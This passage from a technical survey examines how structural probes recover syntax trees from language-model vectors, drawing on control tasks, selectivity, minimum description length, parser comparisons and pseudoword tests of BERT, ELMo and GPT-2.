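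Vigneaux and colleagues report a result that fits copying. For each of 42 relations, they measured how varied the heads are, counting similar words as nearly the same. After controlling for word-order distance, each additional bit of head diversity was associated with the probe recovering about 8 percentage points fewer links. They found no comparable effect for the variety of dependents. Copying would explain this difference if the attention step can transmit only some of the head's content, whereas a probe that merely had trouble with varied words should be affected by both kinds of variety.

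Vigneaux and colleagues conjecture something similar. They note that in earlier work on BERT, most attention heads that follow syntactic links connect a dependent to its syntactic head, not the reverse. This finding also fits a code that records the head's identity, so it is mainly evidence against purely positional codes.

Wattenberg and Viégas provide a more direct test of copying. If a model adds copied content through a matrix, a dictionary should contain two directions for the same concept, one for the word and one for the copy, which they call an echo feature. One fixed matrix should turn many features into their echoes, and finding such a matrix would be strong evidence of copying.

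### Axes for depth, distance, position and meaning

In *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, Limisiewicz and Mareček studied which directions the probes use. Any matrix B is equivalent to a rotation, a separate stretch along each axis, and another rotation. The final rotation doesn't change distances, so a structural probe only needs to rotate the embedding space and multiply each axis by a number. Limisiewicz and Mareček trained one rotation for several tasks at once and separate multipliers for each task. During training, most multipliers shrank to almost zero. Each task uses the axes that kept larger multipliers, so the researchers could count the axes that two tasks share.

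They used BERT-large and the English Web Treebank. Besides depth and distance in the dependency tree, they trained the probe on word order and on WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy, with "dog" below "animal". They also used randomly generated trees as a control. After joint training on layer 16, the 1,024 axes split among the tasks as follows.

| Task | Axes used | Shared with dependency distance |
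|---|---|---|
| Dependency distance | 126 | – |
| Dependency depth | 62 | 48 |
| Word-order distance | 70 | 23 |
| Position in the sentence | 14 | 9 |
| WordNet distance | 131 | 0 |
| WordNet depth | 20 | 0 |

The depth and distance tasks share 48 axes, compared with about 8 expected if each task's axes were chosen at random. In an exact embedding with every root at zero, the two tasks would use the same axes with the same multipliers, but in BERT, 78 of the distance axes are not used for depth.

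Depth also needs far fewer axes than distance. When Limisiewicz and Mareček trained the two tasks separately and added a penalty that pushed more multipliers to zero, a single axis gave a rank correlation of 0.82 with dependency depth, compared with 0.86 for all 137 axes. For distance, the correlation fell from 0.84 with 189 axes to 0.78 with 21 and 0.75 with 14. So depth, unlike distance, comes close to being a feature in the usual sense, a single direction that means the same in every sentence.

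An exact tree embedding can have a depth axis, because one direction can make equal angles with many perpendicular links, as the diagonal of a cube does with the cube's edges. For the 19 links of a 20-word sentence, the cosine of that angle can be as large as 1/√19, or about 0.23, so each step down the tree can move a word up to 0.23 units along the axis. Rotating a sentence's embedding preserves the distances between its words, so the same axis could serve for all sentences.

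By these counts, position accounts for some of the axes used for distance but not most of them, which is evidence against a code built from a word's own position. A word's vector could still encode its head's position along other axes, which this experiment would miss.

The zero overlap with WordNet seems to count against the copied-content explanation. For a word to lie near its head, the probe has to pick up the same content in both. In the head, that content is part of the word's ordinary meaning, so some axes should serve both syntax and meaning. But WordNet covers only one aspect of meaning, and the copied content might be something else, such as tense or part of speech. Limisiewicz and Mareček say they do not claim that syntax and word meaning are unrelated in BERT, only that it encodes these two hierarchies separately.

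The rotation was essential, since scaling BERT's original axes without rotating them first gave a correlation of 0.51 for distance. The features that make up the tree geometry are therefore not the individual numbers in BERT's vectors.

### What a dictionary keeps

A feature dictionary offers a way to list the features without guessing them in advance. It approximates each word's vector as

*h* ≈ *b* + Σ *a*ᵢ*d*ᵢ.

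The vector *b* and the directions *d*ᵢ are the same for all words, and the activations *a*ᵢ, most of them zero, vary from word to word. For two words, let Δ*a*ᵢ be the difference between their activations of feature *i*. The vector *b* cancels, and the probe's squared distance becomes

Σ over *i*, *j* of Δ*a*ᵢ Δ*a*ⱼ (B*d*ᵢ)·(B*d*ⱼ).

Replacing vectors with lists of active features keeps only part of the information required to compute distances with this formula. The activations give the Δ*a*'s, but the distances also depend on the inner product of every pair of directions after the probe's map, and a list of features with descriptions doesn't contain those inner products.

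Suppose two words differ only in that each has one feature the other lacks, and the directions of these two features both have length 1 in the probe space. The squared distance between the words is 2 − 2*g*, where *g* is the inner product of the two directions. It is 2 if the directions are perpendicular, 1 if *g* is 0.5 and 3 if *g* is −0.5. The words have the same active features in all three cases, but their squared distances match different tree distances.

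If the feature directions were all perpendicular in the probe space, the formula would simplify to a sum over the features in which the two words differ, each with its own fixed weight. But a 64-dimensional probe space can hold at most 64 perpendicular directions, and a dictionary may have more than 100,000 features. So either the probe maps nearly all the features to zero, or the angles between their directions affect the distance.

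Still, the inner products are the same for every sentence. One can store them as 64 numbers per feature, the coordinates of its direction in the probe space. If a dictionary reconstructs the vectors well, its activations and these coordinates give the distances in any sentence, which meets one of the two requirements of the strong reduction. The other is that each feature has a meaning one can state, which the formula does not guarantee. A feature might be active on whatever words are below the third branch of the tree, or on words with nothing in common.

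The formula is also only approximate. It omits whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct, even if the probe relies on it. Dictionary training rewards reconstructing the whole vector, and the tree may occupy only a small part of it. Comparing a structural probe's UUAS on the reconstructed vectors with its UUAS on the original vectors would show how much of the tree is lost.

### Grammar in learned dictionaries

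Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, looked for grammatical relations in a dictionary of 64 features. They trained it on word vectors from a small sentence-embedding model, with a second objective that rewarded accurate prediction of part of speech and dependency relation from the features. Some features specialised, including one for which 92% of the words were adjectival modifiers, another for which 80% were roots, and a third for which 61% were subjects.

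A word's relation to its head can be a single-token feature with the same meaning across sentences, at least when training encourages it. This feature covers only the link between the word and its head, not the rest of the path to the root, and it doesn't identify the head. The subject feature also seems to respond to people as well as to subjects, since its top words are "they", "him", "wife" and "husband", and "him" is an object form.

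In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) studied a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features, trained without grammatical labels on one of the last layers of Llama-3-8B. Linear classifiers recovered most parts of speech well from the activations, but no part of speech corresponded to a single feature. Each needed a group of features. The groups differed a lot in size, and those for related categories overlapped. The groups also worked on sentences that hadn't been used to find them.

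Parts of speech should be easier for a dictionary to capture than syntactic relations, since being a noun is a property of a single word. If a dictionary splits even a part of speech into many features, the lack of a feature for a syntactic relation is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent that relation. Wattenberg and Viégas describe similar splitting in an earlier dictionary, which had no general feature for English prepositions but had separate features for prepositions in scientific texts and in discussions of poetry.

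The type of autoencoder also affects the result. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) tested several types on small transformers trained on an artificial grammar. The parts of speech formed clear clusters in the models' vectors, yet all but one of the autoencoders had features that were active together across different parts of speech.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and lists several reasons why a search for a grammatical feature can fail. The researcher may have chosen the wrong layer, the dictionary's constraints may not suit the structure, the training text may lack examples, or the encoder may compute the activations badly. In one experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, a dictionary recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 features per input, but only 23.4% on the same data when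 it could use 50.

Other work selects features by their effects. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a feature's meaning by how it affects the probability of a singular or plural verb. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) uses gradients to find the features that influence a model's behaviour. These methods can identify a feature for "plural" on a noun, but that feature, like "is a subject", doesn't determine which verb the noun belongs to.

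Wattenberg and Viégas proposed training a dictionary on the differences between token vectors instead of the vectors themselves, hoping to find features of relations. An ordinary dictionary already describes these differences to some extent. If "dog" and "chased" are each a sum of a few directions, "chased" minus "dog" is a sum of the same directions with some signs reversed. A feature for the subject relation would add something only if it shortened this description by replacing several word features. One could therefore measure how much of the relation single-word features leave out by comparing how many features each dictionary needs per syntactically linked pair at the same reconstruction error.

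## Whether the probe reads the tree or learns it: control tasks and selectivity

A structural probe is itself a trained model that learns from thousands of correct parses. It could score well because the language model already arranges word vectors like a tree, as we have assumed so far, or because the probe learned enough grammar from the treebank to work out the tree itself.

A powerful enough probe could learn to build the tree itself instead of reading it from the vectors. As long as different sentences get different vectors, the vectors preserve the sentence, so a large network with enough training data could recover the words and parse them even if the language model had learned no grammar. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring this risk by giving each probe a second task that the language model could not have learned and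 checking how well the probe did.

### Random tags and random heads

The second task, called a control task, assigns each word type a random label, which stays the same at every occurrence. The language model's vectors can't encode these labels, because the researchers invent them. A probe can succeed only by identifying the word type from the vector and memorising its label.

For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of 45 tags, using each tag about as often as it occurs in real text. A word keeps its tag in every sentence, so "dog" might always be a preposition and "chased" always a plural noun. The probe can only guess the labels of test words that never occur in the training data, which limits its score.

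The other task was to find the position of each word's head. A fixed random position would not work as a control, because sentences differ in length, so Hewitt and Liang drew one of three rules for each word type. The word attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. In the running example, the draw could turn out like this:

| Word | Rule for its type | Control head | Real head |
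|---|---|---|---|
| The | last word | yesterday | dog |
| dog | itself | dog | chased |
| chased | first word | The | none |
| cats | first word | The | chased |
| yesterday | last word | yesterday | chased |

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the linguistic task minus its accuracy on the control task. A selective probe does well on grammar and badly on the made-up labels, so memorising probably explains little of its success on grammar.

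Hewitt and Liang tested several kinds of probe on layer 1 of ELMo, using the Penn Treebank. The linear probe computes 45 weighted sums of the entries in a word's vector, one per part-of-speech tag. The bilinear probe scores each word *j* as a possible head of word *i* by *h*ⱼᵀA*h*ᵢ, where A is a learned matrix, and picks the word with the highest score. The others are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks with one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The accuracies below are for probes with default settings. The last two columns give selectivity, first with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe's input and hidden layers during training, and then with settings that Hewitt and Liang picked by hand to keep both accuracy and selectivity high.

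| Task | Probe | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity | With dropout | Hand-picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
| Tags | MLP, 1 layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 16.6 |
| Tags | MLP, 2 layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 15.4 |
| Heads | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 | 16.7 | 7.9 |
| Heads | MLP, 1 layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 6.2 |
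| Heads | MLP, 2 layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

On part-of-speech tagging, the MLPs are a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe and far better at memorising, so their extra accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. On predicting dependency heads, the MLPs are clearly more accurate, but the one-layer MLP does slightly better on the random rules than on real syntax.

Hewitt and Liang's discussion gives the bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7 without regularisation, but their table lists 6.6 without regularisation and 16.7 with dropout. So even a probe with a single matrix learned the random rules for more than 80% of words.

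Dropout was the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, but it did little to make the MLPs more selective. Shrinking the hidden layers worked better. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, the one-layer MLP still tagged 97.2% of words correctly, while its accuracy on the control task fell from 92.8% to 80.6%. Training on fewer sentences made the tagging probes more selective, but it made the head-finding probes much less accurate.

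### The same probe on different layers

Part-of-speech probes score higher on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second, and researchers had often concluded from this that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang compared both layers with the random BiLSTM, an untrained network that Hewitt and Manning had also used as a baseline.

| Vectors | Tags, linear: accuracy | Selectivity | Heads, bilinear: accuracy | Selectivity |
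|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 79.9 | −4.3 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 89.7 | 6.7 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 84.5 | 6.2 |

For tagging, layer 2 is 0.6 points less accurate than layer 1 but 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe on layer 1 is more accurate because it can identify the word more easily, and knowing the word is most of what tagging takes. They describe layer 2 as more selective for every probe and both tasks, but the bilinear probe has a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2. With that probe, selectivity therefore doesn't weaken the case for layer 1 in predicting heads.

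The method also has a weakness, because control accuracy (accuracy minus selectivity) does not measure the probe alone. In the table, control accuracy for tags is 75.7 on the untrained network, 71.2 on layer 1 and 65.2 on layer 2, even though the probe and the random labels are the same in all three cases.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this on a small GPT-2 model by comparing the trained model with a copy whose parameters they had all reset to random values. On the random tags, a linear probe's accuracy fell from 48.8% on the trained model to 35.8% on the reset copy, and an MLP's fell from 69.6% to 45.7%. They also tried replacing the probe with a short trained prefix of vectors that makes GPT-2 itself output the label. This prefix method was the least selective of the three on the trained model. But it also had the lowest score on the reset model, barely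 above always giving the most common answer, which suggests that it learns less by itself than the others. The linear probe was more selective than the MLP and scored lower on the reset model.

Control accuracy was higher on the untrained network than on the trained one in the 2019 ELMo experiment, but lower in the GPT-2 experiment. This is probably because the untrained ELMo network kept ELMo's trained word vectors, which make word types easy to tell apart, while the reset GPT-2 kept no trained weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the model and layer as well as the probe, and researchers have to measure it again for each combination.

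### Random trees

Hewitt and Liang did not test the structural probe, and their control for heads cannot be used on it because, as they note, their control tasks do not define trees. In the example above, "dog" attaches only to itself, so no path connects it to the other words and its tree distance to them is undefined.

*The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) describes a control task that randomly assigns one of 45 relation labels to each pair of word types, and *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) uses a similar design for phrase-structure trees. Randomly assigning distances to pairs of types would not work as a control for a structural probe. The probe would fail however good it was at memorising, because the distances might not fit any tree. For example, no tree could put "dog" and "chased" at a distance of 1,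 "chased" and "cats" at 1, and "dog" and "cats" at 4.

*Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* includes a control whose target distances come from actual trees. Limisiewicz and Mareček assigned randomly generated trees to the sentences of the English Web Treebank and trained probes on BERT-large to predict distances and depths in those trees. Each number below is a rank correlation for the best layer.

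| Probe | Real distance | Random distance | Real depth | Random depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural probe | 0.843 | 0.242 | 0.856 | 0.206 |
| Orthogonal probe (one rotation, then a multiplier per axis) | 0.842 | 0.220 | 0.858 | 0.136 |
| Multipliers only, no rotation | 0.513 | 0.149 | 0.459 | 0.008 |

The scores on random trees come from the training sentences, because a random tree for one sentence gives no information about the tree for another. The scores on real trees come from new sentences, so the comparison favours the random trees, but the structural probe still does far worse on them.

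Even the 0.242 probably does not come entirely from memorisation. The version with only multipliers has 1,024 adjustable numbers, far too few to store the training set's more than 1.5 million distances, yet it reached 0.149. Limisiewicz and Mareček suggest that the probes learn some basic properties of trees. Word order may also help, since the probe for random distances shared 50 of the 70 axes used for word-order distance, when about 18 would be expected by chance.

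This is good evidence that a structural probe can't simply store trees. But it doesn't measure the memorising that worried Hewitt and Liang, in which the probe learns something about each word type and applies it in new sentences. Measuring that requires a control tree built from the words of the sentence by a fixed rule. Nobody seems to have published such a control for tree distances.

The simplest way to build a control task for trees would be to modify Hewitt and Liang's rules. Dropping the rule "attach to itself" and always attaching the last word to the first gives every sentence a proper tree. But no two words are then more than three links apart, so the trees are much shallower than real ones.

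A better rule gives each word type a random rank. The highest-ranked word in a sentence is the root, and every other word attaches to the nearest word with a higher rank, or to the one on the left if two are equally near. If a type occurs twice, the earlier token ranks higher. Each head outranks its dependents, so the links cannot form a loop and the result is always a tree. Suppose the ranks in the running example are 2 for "The", 5 for "dog", 1 for "chased", 4 for "cats" and 3 for "yesterday". Then "dog" is the root, "The", "chased" and "cats" attach to it, and "yesterday" attaches to "cats".

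About two thirds of the links in such trees would join neighbouring words, compared with about half in the Penn Treebank, so researchers would have to subtract the word-order chain's score on each kind of tree from the probe's score before comparing the two. They would also need several random draws, because a single high rank for "the" would change the trees of most sentences. A linear map may also be unable to turn ranks into distances, in which case a low control score would show only that this probe cannot learn this rule.

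For probes that predict numbers, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) replaces selectivity with the score 1 − (error on the task / error on the control), where the control uses shuffled targets. The score is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one whose error is the same on the task and the control. It would suit the structural probe, whose training loss is already an average error.

Control tasks remain standard practice, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them as the baseline for probes. Recent studies tend to design the random labels to test for the shortcut of most concern. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe might merely detect how far along a chain of reasoning a vector came from, so one control gives all vectors from the same position the same random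 label. *Refit the Probe* (2026) swaps whole sequences of labels between inputs, which preserves anything the probe could guess from position alone. For a structural probe, the obvious shortcuts are word identity and word order.

### Counting parameters and resetting models

A structural probe of rank 64 on BERT-large has 65,536 parameters, about 2,000 of which only determine the rotation of the probe space. This is far fewer than a parser has, but it doesn't rule out memorising. The linear tagging probe has only about 46,000 parameters, and it learned 71.2% of the random tags. The structural probe's form limits it more than its size does. It applies the same map to both words and can combine them only by taking the distance between the results, and these distances have to fit all pairs of words at once.

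The form of the probe matters, since the structural probe depends more than the bilinear probe on what the language model has learned. On the untrained network, the bilinear probe finds the heads of 79.9% of words, while the structural probe recovers 59.8% of the links. On ELMo's layer 1 the figures are 89.7% and 77.0%, so training the language model adds about 10 points to the bilinear probe's score and 17 to the structural probe's. The scores aren't fully comparable, because the bilinear probe chooses each head separately and must get the direction right. But its task is harder, which makes its high score on a network that has learned nothing from context more striking.

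Comparing a trained language model with an untrained one on the same real trees shows how much of the probe's score depends on training the model. A control task keeps the trained model but scrambles the labels, which shows how much the probe can memorise from that model's vectors.

For structural probes, the untrained network partly serves the purpose of a control task. Its vectors contain the identity of each word and some trace of word order, so a probe that built trees from memorised facts about word types would succeed on them too. But the probe's UUAS on these vectors is only about 11 points above that of the word-order chain.

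Comparing against an untrained network cannot rule out that training makes certain ingredients of parsing easier to read. A trained model might mark nouns and determiners clearly without linking them, and the probe might then learn from the treebank that a determiner belongs to the noun after it. The score would rise with training even though the model didn't represent the tree. Chen and colleagues treat a low score on vectors without syntax as a sign of a good probe, and they report that adding a recurrent layer turns their probe into a parser. Their criterion detects probes that can parse from scratch, but not ones that need a few clues from the model.

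Vigneaux and colleagues added another kind of baseline, a version of the language model RoBERTa that other researchers had trained on sentences with their words shuffled. This model had learned which words occur together but had seen no normal syntax. It showed none of the patterns that Vigneaux and colleagues had found across grammatical relations.

### Whether the distinction makes sense

Some critics reject the question of whether a probe reads the tree or learns it. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, call it a false dichotomy. They define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing the vector *R* reduces uncertainty about the label *T*:

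I(*T*; *R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*).

H is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits. A probe's errors give an upper limit on H(*T* | *R*), and a better probe gives a tighter limit. On this view, researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex.

Under this definition, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the bare sentence does. Computing the vectors from the sentence can't add information. It doesn't lose any either, because two different sentences almost never receive identical vectors, so in principle a function exists that turns the vectors back into the sentence. The same holds for a randomly initialised network, as long as it keeps sentences distinct. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language and nothing about the representations.

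They also object to control tasks themselves. Each word type has one fixed label, so in the control task "love" is either always a noun or always a verb, which removes the ambiguity that makes tagging interesting. The best solution to such a task is a lookup table with no learned parameters, so maximising selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. But people memorise a lot when they learn a language, most obviously its words.

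Pimentel and colleagues compare BERT with vectors that ignore context, instead of using random labels. Before probing, the uncertainty about an English word's part of speech is 3.61 bits. Their best probe on multilingual BERT reduced this to 0.23 bits, and their best probe on fastText, which has one vector per word type, reduced it to 0.39. For the relation label of a given link, uncertainty fell from 4.48 bits to 0.45 with BERT and 1.00 with fastText. The difference between the two, 12% of the initial uncertainty, was the largest gain over fastText they found in eleven languages. For parts of speech, BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven.

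In the other six languages the estimated gain was slightly negative. The true gain in mutual information cannot be negative, because BERT's vectors determine the word type. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative estimates to the difficulty of learning the required functions from limited data. Their own results therefore depend on how easily a probe can extract the information, and they recommend that future work define this ease of extraction properly.

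*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) replies that estimating mutual information was never the goal. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable original, because the measure does not account for the work needed to break the code. A table that assigns every sentence its own whole number contains as much information as BERT. Hewitt and colleagues prefer a measure of usable information, which replaces H(*T* | *R*) with the lowest uncertainty that any probe from a chosen family can reach.

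The choice of family is then a hypothesis about how the model encodes the property. Hewitt and colleagues give the 2019 structural probe as an example, where the family consists of all squared distances under a linear map. This answers the information-theoretic objection fairly well. Hewitt and Manning claimed that distances of this form between BERT's vectors approximate the tree. That is more specific than the undisputed claim that the vectors determine the tree, and it would not hold for a sentence's words or an arbitrary code for them. But the reply doesn't provide a way to tell how much of the probe's score comes from training on the treebank.

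### Measuring the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose to measure how much the probe itself contributes. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She can use a probe to compress the labels, but Bob then needs the probe to decode them. The description length is the total number of bits needed to send the probe and the compressed labels.

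One way to estimate the description length directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. The other is simpler. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed, she and the receiver train the same probe on them, and she uses it to compress the next batch. They then retrain on all the labels sent and repeat until they reach the full dataset. If the vectors show a clear pattern, the probe finds it after a few examples and most of the labels take few bits to send.

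They applied this to ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's two-layer MLP and random tags:

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the random tags, but describing them takes about 1.7 times as many bits as describing the real tags. At the higher layers it takes more than five times as many. Voita and Titov also varied the size and depth of the probe. On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags in 8 of 10 settings, but their description length was never shorter. The method therefore needs less hand-tuning than selectivity, though a researcher still has to choose a type of probe.

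Nobody seems to have computed a description length for structural probes. Their absolute-error loss would be easy to convert into bits, since it corresponds to a Laplace distribution around each predicted distance. But the distances within a sentence are not independent. In a 20-word sentence, 19 links determine all 190 distances, so adding up the bits for every pair would count the same information many times. A plot of UUAS against the number of training sentences would be a cruder substitute.

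Hewitt and colleagues introduced conditional probing to address a different problem, that ordinary comparisons can miss what a layer adds to a plain word vector. If a layer encoded part of speech only where the word's identity leaves it ambiguous, an ordinary comparison would rank the layer below the plain vector, even though the layer contains information the vector lacks. They therefore train one probe on the plain vector and the layer's vector side by side, and another on the plain vector and a row of zeros. The difference between the two probes' performance measures what the layer adds.

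Conditional probing answered part of the question about ELMo's layers. In the ordinary comparison with layer 0, layer 1 has 0.20 more bits of usable information about parts of speech and layer 2 has 0.16 more. With conditional probing, the gains are 0.22 and 0.20. Layer 1 still leads, but much of its original lead came from preserving word identity. For structural probes, the useful baseline would be the untrained network's vector, because layer 0 doesn't encode word order and has almost no information about the tree to subtract.

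In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) accept that complexity matters, but instead of choosing one probe they train many, plot accuracy against complexity, and compare representations by the area under the best results. Under some measures of complexity, the simplest tagging probes did best on arbitrary vectors that only identify the word, so always preferring simple probes would lead to the absurd conclusion that BERT's vectors encode less grammar than these arbitrary ones.

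"Pareto Probing" attributes the small differences between representations to easy tasks, since looking up a word's most common tag in a table already gets 86% of English tags right. The representations differed much more on parsing whole dependency trees. The probe was a simplified parser, and its complexity was measured by how well it could memorise shuffled heads. For English, the area under the curve of accuracy against complexity was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText. In Marathi, which has a very small treebank, BERT was slightly behind fastText. The shuffled heads do not form trees, so they can't serve as a control for a probe that predicts tree distances.

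### A parser with the same distance

If the structural probe is so restricted, one might ask how it differs from a small parser. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* compares the two directly. Hall Maudslay and colleagues kept the structural probe's distance function, with the same matrix B and the same number of parameters, and replaced only the training loss. The new loss comes from the structured perceptron, an established method for training parsers:

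(total predicted length of the true tree's links) − (total predicted length of the minimum spanning tree's links).

The minimum spanning tree is by definition the shortest, so the loss is never negative, and it is zero when the true tree is just as short. In the running example, the faulty predictions put "cats" and "yesterday" 1.3 apart and "chased" and "yesterday" 1.4 apart. The true tree's length is 0.9 + 1.1 + 1.2 + 1.4 = 4.6 and the predicted tree's is 4.5, so the loss is 0.1. Raising the distance between "cats" and "yesterday" to 1.7 brings the loss to zero, even though every predicted distance is still wrong.

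The structural probe and the parser were both trained on the last layer of multilingual BERT for Arabic, Basque, Czech, English, Finnish, Japanese, Korean, Tamil and Turkish, with at most 12,000 sentences per language. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of the nine languages, including English, where it led by 11.1 points. The structural probe had the higher distance Spearman in all nine, with especially large gaps in Arabic and Japanese.

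This result is expected, given the two losses. The structural probe trains on all distances, while the parser trains only on which links belong in the tree. The parser can therefore succeed by placing linked words near each other and all other words far apart, without ranking the far ones. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues built each model's tree and counted distances along its links, the gap in distance Spearman shrank to an average of 0.0006 in the parser's favour. They tentatively recommend UUAS as the better measure, because parsing researchers know it well and nobody has shown why the ranking of all distances matters more.

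Hewitt and Manning's hypothesis is about the distances between all pairs of words, which justifies using the distance Spearman. A parser that only separates near from far pairs tests a weaker claim, and its loss doesn't fix the scale of the distances. The loss would be zero even for a map that sent every word to the same point. The structural probe's loss is therefore more relevant to whether BERT's vectors have the geometry of a tree, though its UUAS underestimates how many links a linear map can recover.

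A reviewer objected that building the tree into the training loss makes it impossible to tell whether the probe found trees on its own. Hall Maudslay and colleagues answered that the structural probe trains on the same trees, converted into tables of distances. Both models do learn from the treebank, but the comparison does not show whether the parser's extra 11 points in English come from structure that the distance loss misses or from better use of the treebank. Training both models on the vectors of an untrained network would help to separate these explanations, since a parser with the same advantage there would be learning more by itself, but the study has no such baseline.

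## Word meaning and word order as rival explanations

A probe can be selective, scoring high on grammar and low on random labels, and still track something that only correlates with syntax. In ordinary text, words linked in the parse tree usually fit together in meaning and stand close together. "Dog" and "chased" are neighbours in the running example, and dogs often chase things, so a probe could link the two words without using grammar. To test these rival explanations, researchers need sentences that keep the grammar but remove the meaning or move the linked words apart.

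### Pseudowords in place of content words

In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky published the example "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but makes no sense. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, argued that anyone who claims a model knows syntax should test it on sentences like this. They built a corpus of Jabberwocky sentences, named after Lewis Carroll's poem, in which many of the content words are replaced with pseudowords, strings of letters that could be English words but have no meaning.

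The pseudowords came from a database of 358,534 one-syllable nonwords. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used a subset that an earlier researcher had checked for plausibility, and they added regular English endings by rule to get 1,361 word types. They then replaced words in the test sentences of the English Web Treebank whenever they had a pseudoword with the same detailed part of speech, such as "plural noun". "The dog chased cats yesterday" might become "The snelf drobed plonts yesterday". The parse tree stays the same, and a reader can still tell that the snelf did something to the plonts.

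They trained the probes on normal sentences and tested them on both versions of the test set. A probe that relied only on syntax would score the same on both. They probed the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. They scored the structural probe by distance Spearman, and the parser from *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, which they call the perceptron probe, by UUAS.

Two of the baselines, the word-order chain and the majority tree, ignore the words completely, so neither changes when pseudowords replace them. The majority tree depends only on the length of the sentence. For five-word sentences, for example, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell counted how often each pair of positions was linked in the training data, then gave every five-word sentence the tree whose links had the highest total count. For sentences longer than 40 words, they used the chain instead because there were too few examples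 to count.

A third baseline gives a probe some information about the words but none about context. It joins each word's fastText vector to BERT's vector for the word's position.

All the probes did worse on the Jabberwocky sentences. The perceptron probe lost 15.4 UUAS points on average over the three models, though BERT still led the fastText baseline by 20.4 points. With the structural probe, BERT's lead over the majority tree shrank from 0.078 to 0.037 and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 fell to 0.580, below the word-order chain's 0.584.

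Hall Maudslay and Cotterell report that the models' leads over the majority tree shrank by 53% and 77%. Because the majority tree scores the same on both test sets, the models' own scores fell by as much as their leads did, 0.041 for BERT and 0.057 for RoBERTa. The percentages are large mainly because the leads were small from the start. Even on normal text, the majority tree, which ignores the words, came within 0.08 of BERT's distance Spearman, so a good score on this measure is weak evidence of syntax.

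Hall Maudslay and Cotterell concluded that existing probes do not isolate syntax, so researchers should not cite them as evidence about it. They did not conclude that BERT lacks syntax, because the lower scores on Jabberwocky sentences could come from the probes. The probes learned from text where meaning and grammar go together, and may have picked up directions that encode meaning. Training the probes on Jabberwocky sentences as well would have tested the models more fairly, but they did not have enough pseudowords.

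They would be cautious even about a near-perfect score, because a five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees without directions and labels. Some of these trees are much more common than others, and a probe can score better by learning which ones are common. With directions and labels, there are more than a billion possible trees.

In *The Banana-Exporting Casino Imprisoned the Neutron*, Chervenak points out that the models had never seen the pseudowords in training, so they could not have learned how these words behave grammatically. Part of the drop may therefore be due to the words being unfamiliar rather than to the loss of meaning.

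Hall Maudslay and Cotterell may have made this worse by using only the vector of the first piece when a model's tokeniser split a word, whereas Hewitt and Manning averaged the vectors of all the pieces. Tokenisers split unfamiliar words more often than common ones, so the ending that marks "drobed" as a verb may be in a piece whose vector the probe never received. BERT and RoBERTa can pass information about the ending back to the first piece, but GPT-2 can't because it processes text from left to right, which may be one reason it scored below the chain.

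### Nonsense made of real words

Chervenak avoided unfamiliar words by building nonsense sentences from ordinary English ones. Chervenak replaced the content words of Penn Treebank sentences with other words from the corpus that have the same grammatical tags, including a detailed tag for the arguments a word takes. For each sentence, Chervenak generated ten candidates and kept the one whose words were least likely to occur together. For example, "The company is being acquired" became "The freezer is being adjourned". Chervenak discarded any sentence for which an automatic parser no longer found the original tree.

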